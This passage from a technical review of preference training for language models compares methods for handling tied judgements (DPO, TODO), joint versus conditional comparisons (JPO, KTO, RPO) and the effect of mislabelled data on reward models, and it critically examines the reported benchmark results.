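| DPO on clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO on clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao-Kupper version on clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

The model trained only on clear pairs often had a strong preference between two almost equal translations. This is good evidence that ties contain information, because discarding them means never teaching the model when to be indifferent. The published version (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also reports improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

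Guo and colleagues set a harder test. Chen, Yang and colleagues added ties to the clear pairs they already had, but Guo and colleagues always used 20,000 pairs, so each tie replaced a clear preference. They took the pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that GPT-4 had scored, and counted equal scores as ties. They then trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B with either DPO or their own method, TODO, which uses Rao and Kupper's formula with a threshold of 0.5. GPT-4 Turbo scored the resulting models' answers on MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions:

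| Ties in training data | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama, DPO | Llama, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO scored higher than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons. It also beat DPO when there were no ties, so some of its advantage must come from the way the threshold changes training on clear pairs. Mistral's scores fell with both methods as the share of ties grew, while Llama did best with 20% ties. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, training with ties raised TODO's average by at most 0.15 points over training without them.

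These ties came from GPT-4's scores, and those in Chen, Yang and colleagues' experiments came from automatic measures. Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral on human votes from Chatbot Arena and tested how often it predicted the winner of new comparisons. When 17% of the training pairs were ties, DPO's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.3%, while TODO's rose from 76.8% to 78.5%.

TODO achieved that increase with a threshold of 0.1. The increase shrank to 0.3 points at a threshold of 0.5, and at 0.8, ties reduced accuracy by 0.9 points. Differences this small could be due to chance. The experiments make a good case for using ties that a developer already has, provided the training method allows for them, but they don't show that a tie is as useful as a clear preference.

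### Filtering ties out

Some developers use ties to learn about their annotators and then remove them before training. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this in three steps:

1. They estimate how often each annotator answers "A", "B" or "tie" when each of these is the true answer. The true answers are unknown, so they estimate both together, alternating between them until the estimates settle.
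2. They find the most likely answer for each pair and remove the pair if that answer is a tie.
3. They give the remaining pairs more weight in DPO if reliable annotators agreed on the winner.

This method can recognise someone who calls ties to avoid choosing, so it deals with careless ties better than a simple majority vote would. But the third step ignores ties, because Huang and colleagues see them as uncertainty rather than disagreement. If p is the share of the remaining votes for A, weighted by reliability, their measure of consistency is

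s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose five equally reliable annotators judge a pair. If three pick A and two call a tie, s is 1 because all the remaining votes are for A, the same as if all five had picked A. If four pick A and one picks B, s is only 0.28. The method therefore treats A's lead as certain in the first case, although two of the five annotators saw no difference. Davidson's formula would instead count the two ties as evidence that A is only slightly better.

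Huang and colleagues discarded ties and report better results than standard methods, but they also changed how they labelled and weighted the other pairs. The improvement doesn't show that discarding ties is better than training on them.

### When a lower tie rate is an improvement

A lower tie rate helps if the new decisive answers are mostly right. In Landesberg's study, the judge model used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When the judge compared 7,000 pairs directly, it called a tie on only 3.9%.

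In 3,662 of those pairs, the judge gave both responses the same score although their reference scores differed. When it compared these responses directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of these ties came from a coarse scale rather than from equally good responses, so having fewer of them was an improvement.

Forcing people to guess reduces ties but lowers accuracy. Suppose annotators give decisive answers on 70 of 100 pairs and get 80% of them right. A new format then reduces the number of ties from 30 to 5. If the 25 extra answers are random guesses, accuracy across all 95 decisive answers falls to about 72%. If 78.5% of the extra answers are right, accuracy stays at about 80%, and the developer has 25 additional useful labels.

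A high tie rate can also be correct. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, 94.6% of pairs tied on safety. If those pairs really were equally safe, forcing a choice would make nearly all the labels guesses and limit agreement to about 53%.

A developer can check whether a tie hides a preference by asking annotators who call a tie which response they would pick if they had to, with the response order randomised. If different people mostly pick the same one, they shared a preference that the tie didn't record. If they split evenly, the responses may be equal or people may have opposite tastes, and a repeat test can help tell which. Recording both answers preserves the original tie for training. Bansal and colleagues' annotators usually picked a winner in joint comparisons, but without a check like this, we can't tell how many of those choices were guesses.

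## Whether joint comparisons train better models

In 2024, Bansal and colleagues ran the main test of whether joint comparisons train better models. Models trained with joint comparisons did better than models trained on conditional comparisons alone. But GPT-3.5 supplied all the training labels, so the result may not hold for comparisons made by people.

### From DPO to JPO

In DPO, which needs no separate reward model, Rafailov and colleagues give response y to prompt x the score

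s(x, y) = λ log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training, and π₀ and λ are again the baseline model and the strength of the penalty for leaving it. The score is positive if training has made the response more probable. If an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂, the loss is

loss = −log σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose λ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser. The scores are then 0.07 and −0.07, the predicted chance of the annotator's choice is 53%, and the loss is 0.63, down from 0.69 before training.

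Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), from Bansal and colleagues, uses the probability that the model would write both the prompt and the response. This joint probability is π(x) · π(y | x), so the score splits into two terms:

λ log [π(x, y) / π₀(x, y)] = s(x, y) + u(x), where u(x) = λ log [π(x) / π₀(x)]

The first term is DPO's score. The second measures how much more probable training has made the prompt itself. If an annotator prefers y₁ as an answer to x₁ over y₂ as an answer to x₂, the loss is

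loss = −log σ([s(x₁, y₁) + u(x₁)] − [s(x₂, y₂) + u(x₂)])

When the prompts are the same, u(x₁) and u(x₂) cancel, which leaves DPO. (The published formula lacks the minus sign. Minimising it as printed would train the model towards the rejected responses.)

JPO's extra term changes the probability a chatbot assigns to a prompt. Although the user always supplies the prompt, this change can replace the prompt offset that DPO leaves out. Take the earlier scores of 0.9 and 0.7 for the fruit lists A and B, and 0.4 and 0.2 for the beach responses E and D. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the baseline model writes the two responses to each prompt equally often. The ideal model writes A and E 73% of the time each, so B and D both fall from 50% to 27%. B and D therefore have the same DPO score, −0.12, although B's original score is 0.5 higher. JPO can recover the missing 0.5 by increasing the probability of the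 fruit prompt relative to the beach prompt about 12-fold.

More generally, if the reward and the penalty apply to prompts and responses together, the ideal model scales each prompt's probability in proportion to Z(x), the offset that DPO omits.

The prompt term is a drawback when prompts are long. If training makes every token (a word or part of a word) in a 300-token Reddit post 1% more probable, the whole post becomes about 20 times as probable, which changes the loss as much as making the summary 20 times as probable. Training can therefore reduce the loss partly by changing how well the model predicts Reddit posts, which doesn't make it better at summarising them.

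### The 2024 results

Bansal and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small open model that newer models have since surpassed. They first trained it on example responses, then trained it further using either DPO on conditional comparisons or JPO on both conditional and joint comparisons.

They also tried a third method, KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which trains on single responses labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs.

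The tasks were the same Reddit summaries and helpfulness dialogues as in the annotation study. For 500 test prompts, GPT-3.5 compared the trained model's answer with the reference answer in the dataset. The win rates are averages over three training runs and three sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's answers are:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 43.8% | 57.4% |
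| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogues, and led at every temperature. Its lead over KTO on summaries varied more, from 0.9 points at the lowest temperature to zero at the middle one and 3.6 at the highest.

The 3.3-point gain on dialogues is not firmly established. If each method had answered 500 separate prompts once, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 6 points. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the researchers averaged several sets of answers.

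### More data or better data

The main JPO run had about twice as many comparisons as DPO, so the researchers also trained smaller versions for summaries:

| Training data | Approximate number of comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional only (DPO) | 7,200 | 67.7% |
| Joint only (JPO) | 7,700 | 71.7% |
| Half conditional, half joint (JPO) | 7,200 | 71.9% |
| All conditional and all joint (JPO) | 14,900 | 72.9% |

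With equal amounts of data, JPO still led by 4.2 points, so the extra comparisons explain only about one point of the original 5.2-point lead. Another experiment also suggests that the extra comparisons contributed little. As the researchers increased the number of joint comparisons from 100 to 9,000, the win rate rose from 42.4% to 71.7%, but it changed by less than one point after 4,000. They didn't report a run with equal amounts of data for dialogues, where JPO's advantage over DPO was smaller.

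The two datasets had equal numbers of comparisons, but each joint comparison covers two prompts, so the joint data probably included around 10,000 different prompts, compared with 7,200 in the conditional data. Some of the gain could come from this extra variety.

The training settings may also have favoured JPO. The researchers tried three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the model, and used identical settings for JPO and DPO. The best rate can differ a lot between methods. Ethayarajh and colleagues found, for example, that KTO usually works best with a rate 2 to 10 times DPO's, so DPO might have done better here with a rate chosen for it.

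### GPT-3.5 as annotator and judge

GPT-3.5 both labelled the training data and judged the results, using similar criteria each time. A model that learned GPT-3.5's preferences, including any that people don't share, would therefore score well. All three methods had this advantage, but the one that learned those preferences best would benefit most.

In the annotation study, GPT-3.5 agreed with people on only 63% of conditional comparisons of summaries. If people also agree with 63% of its verdicts on the trained models, whichever answer it picks, then a gain of 5.2 points by its verdicts would be a gain of only 5.2 × (0.63 − 0.37), or about 1.4 points, by theirs. The gain would be larger if people agree with GPT-3.5 more often when one answer is clearly better, which they might. The researchers didn't have people judge the trained models, so we don't know how often they would agree.

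The researchers didn't train on the human comparisons either. The study therefore supports using joint comparisons to improve training when a model provides the labels. People found joint comparisons of summaries harder to agree on, while GPT-3.5 was slightly more consistent on them, so human labels might produce a smaller gain or none.

### How KTO came close

KTO used no joint labels, yet on summaries it scored within half a point of both JPO runs that used about as many comparisons as DPO. So a developer could apparently get most of the improvement on summaries by changing the training method and keeping the conditional labels. But on dialogues, KTO did no better than DPO.

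KTO may benefit from an implicit comparison across prompts. It compares each response's score with a reference point rather than with the score of another response to the same prompt. The reference point is an estimate of how far the model has moved from the baseline, and all responses in a training batch share it, whatever their prompts.

KTO also competes with joint comparisons in the situation that suits them best, where a developer has only one response to each prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by training Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a public dataset of human preferences:

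| Method | Win rate against reference answers |
|---|---|
| DPO | 60.0% |
| KTO, all responses | 65.2% |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 63.1% |

Using one response per prompt cut the training data by 72%, and KTO still did at least as well as DPO. (Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.)

But the researchers took the good and bad labels from conditional preferences, calling a response good if it had beaten another response to the same prompt and bad if it had lost. A developer with one response per prompt would have to ask people whether each response is good, and their answers would depend on how lenient they are, as ratings do.

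### Comparisons that nobody made

Bansal and colleagues also tested JPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 varied prompts. For training, they took about 60,000 conditional comparisons from UltraFeedback. They made joint comparisons from these by pairing the winner for one prompt with the loser for another and assuming that the winner was better, so they collected no joint judgements. JPO's score, adjusted for answer length, was 1.8 points higher than DPO's.

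The annotation study gives good reason to doubt those labels, because its annotators preferred an earlier winner to an earlier loser only about half the time.

Training with these labels still improved the model slightly, perhaps because the correct labels outweighed the wrong ones or because the model benefited from seeing responses in more combinations. Either way, this result gives developers no reason to pay people for joint comparisons, because the improvement didn't require any.

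Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, tested the same shortcut more thoroughly. Their method compares every winner in a training batch with every loser. With eight prompts in a batch, this gives 64 pairs, of which only eight share a prompt. They trained Mistral-7B on dialogues with several ways of weighting the pairs, and GPT-4 judged the results:

| Weighting | Win rate |
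|---|---|
| Only pairs that share a prompt (DPO) | 72.3% |
| All pairs equally | 68.4% |
| 80% on the pair that shares a prompt, the rest spread evenly | 69.9% |
| More weight for more similar prompts | 78.5% |

Treating every winner as better than every loser produced a worse model than DPO did, which fits the reversals in the annotation study. Weighting the pairs by prompt similarity produced a better one than DPO. Yin and colleagues conclude that only responses to related prompts make useful pairs. Similar prompts also have similar offsets, so leaving the offset out of the loss, as their method does, causes less error for those pairs.

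The way pairs are weighted makes this conclusion less certain. The weight of a pair is proportional to e^(−d/τ), where d measures how different the two prompts are in meaning and τ is 0.5. If all eight prompts in a batch are unrelated, with d close to 1, the pair that shares a prompt gets about 51% of the weight and each of the others gets 7%. This weighting lies between the two simpler schemes, which both did worse than DPO. So unless chance played a part, the gain must come mostly from batches that happened to contain related prompts.

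Some of the difference in win rates for dialogues could well be due to chance. Nearly all the rates match a whole or half number of wins out of 256, which suggests a test of 256 prompts. With so few prompts, a difference of 6 points between two methods could be random. For summaries, the method made little difference, scoring 50.0% compared with DPO's 48.8%.

### Training on wrong labels

If people make more mistakes in one format than another, a developer needs to know how much damage the mistakes do. To study this, Wu took 160,800 conditional comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, swapped the winner and loser in some of them, and trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu tested both on 8,552 comparisons with unchanged labels.

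The reward margin is the average amount by which the model scores the winner above the loser. It fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the winner gets the higher score, fell much more slowly. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (points) | Pairs where the model's choice changed |
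|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

Wu argues that developers who check only accuracy would miss the damage. But a smaller margin isn't harmful in itself. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score margin of 1. If a developer swaps 10% of the labels at random, A wins 68% of the time and the margin shrinks to 0.78. With 30% swapped, A wins 59% of the time and the margin is 0.37. A still wins more often than B until half the labels are swapped. By this arithmetic, the margin would halve with about 23% of the labels swapped, which is between Wu's two figures.

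Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so shrinking all the differences between them does no harm. In reinforcement learning, smaller rewards have less influence relative to the penalty for leaving the baseline, but a developer can correct for this by reducing λ.

With 10% of the labels swapped, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but its choice changed on 11.3% of test pairs, which is more worrying. About 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right, so these mostly cancelled out in the accuracy score. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

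Wrong labels also made the reward model rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. When Wu swapped half the labels, so that they carried no information, longer responses still tended to score higher.

### Best-of-n sampling with damaged reward models

Wu then tested whether damaged reward models select worse responses. A language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses.

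With a reward model trained on the original labels, picking the best of 64 responses raised the grade by 0.335 over a random response. The gain shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and it disappeared at 50%. The reward models trained with wrong labels still gave the selected responses higher scores as the number of responses to pick from grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the selection was working.

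The reward model trained on the original labels graded its own choices as well as those of the others, so it was bound to look best. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of those labels were already wrong, and Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the dataset's annotators only about 63% of the time. The experiment shows that damaged reward models diverge from the one trained on the original labels, but it doesn't measure how much worse people would find their choices.

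### Where the errors fall

Which pairs were mislabelled mattered more than how many. Wu swapped the labels of either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins (close pairs) or the 30% with the largest (clear pairs). Swapping the clear pairs left most of the reward margin intact and changed the smaller model's choice on 23% of test pairs. Swapping the close pairs nearly eliminated the margin and changed the model's choice on 40%, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random.

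This matters for joint comparisons because they probably change where errors fall. Return to the worked example in which a conditional comparison produces 67.5% correct labels and quality varies as much between prompts as within them. Call a pair close if the true difference in quality is below 0.5. The accuracy formula then gives the following numbers of wrong labels per 100 comparisons:

| Format | On close pairs | On clearer pairs | Total |
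|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 16.8 | 15.7 | 32.5 |
| Joint, annotators equally sharp | 12.1 | 15.4 | 27.5 |
| Joint, annotators 29% less sharp | 12.6 | 19.9 | 32.5 |

If annotators are equally sharp in both formats, nearly all the improvement comes from fewer errors on close pairs. If they are 29% less sharp in joint comparisons, both formats produce the same number of errors, but joint comparisons still produce fewer on close pairs. According to Wu's results, the joint labels would then do less damage, though a developer who only counted errors would see no difference.

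The first reason to be careful with this argument is that Wu reversed every label in the group of close pairs. Annotators who can't tell two responses apart guess, and half their guesses are right. These guesses partly cancel out, whereas reversing every label trains the reward model to prefer the worse response. Ordinary mistakes on close pairs therefore probably do much less damage than the reversed labels did in the experiment.

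Mistakes in joint comparisons may be systematic. If annotators favour responses about subjects they like, or responses to easier prompts, collecting more labels won't remove the resulting bias.

Huang and colleagues weight each pair by how far reliable annotators agree on it. This can reduce the influence of doubtful labels in either format, though an evenly split pair still gets a weight of 0.5, compared with a maximum of 1. The weighting only helps with errors that annotators don't share. If every annotator favours the easier prompt, their labels get full weight because they agree.

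### Training across prompts since 2024

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained language models on joint comparisons made by people, or to have compared the two formats using human labels. Joint comparisons did better in simulations by Sun and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, but the labels came from existing reward models.

Other recent work uses relations between prompts without asking anyone to compare responses across prompts. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) start with an instruction that contains several requirements and have a language model change one of them, such as changing "use at most 100 words" to "use at most 200 words". A 150-word response fails the first instruction but satisfies the second, so it can be the losing response under one prompt and the winning response under the other.

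Code checks which requirements each response meets, and the results determine the pairs used for DPO or KTO. With DPO, this raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 52.8 to as much as 62.4 across four instruction-following tests. The best competing method reached 55.5.

Each training pair still has a single prompt, so the comparisons are conditional. The second prompt only helps the researchers find informative responses. This avoids the difficulty of judging across prompts, but it works only for requirements that code can check, such as length or format, not for qualities such as kindness or good judgement. Li and colleagues also describe IOPO, a 2025 method that learns from preferences over prompts as well as responses.

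A direct test with human labels would be affordable. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 4,000 joint comparisons were enough for almost the full gain on summaries. *HREF* paid 80 cents per answer. At that rate, collecting 4,000 comparisons in each format, with one person judging each, would cost about $6,400. A developer could train a Bradley-Terry reward model on each set. This kind of model treats both formats in the same way and needs no term for the prompt's probability. The developer could then use each model to pick the best of several responses to new prompts, and have a separate group of people judge the picks without knowing which model made them.
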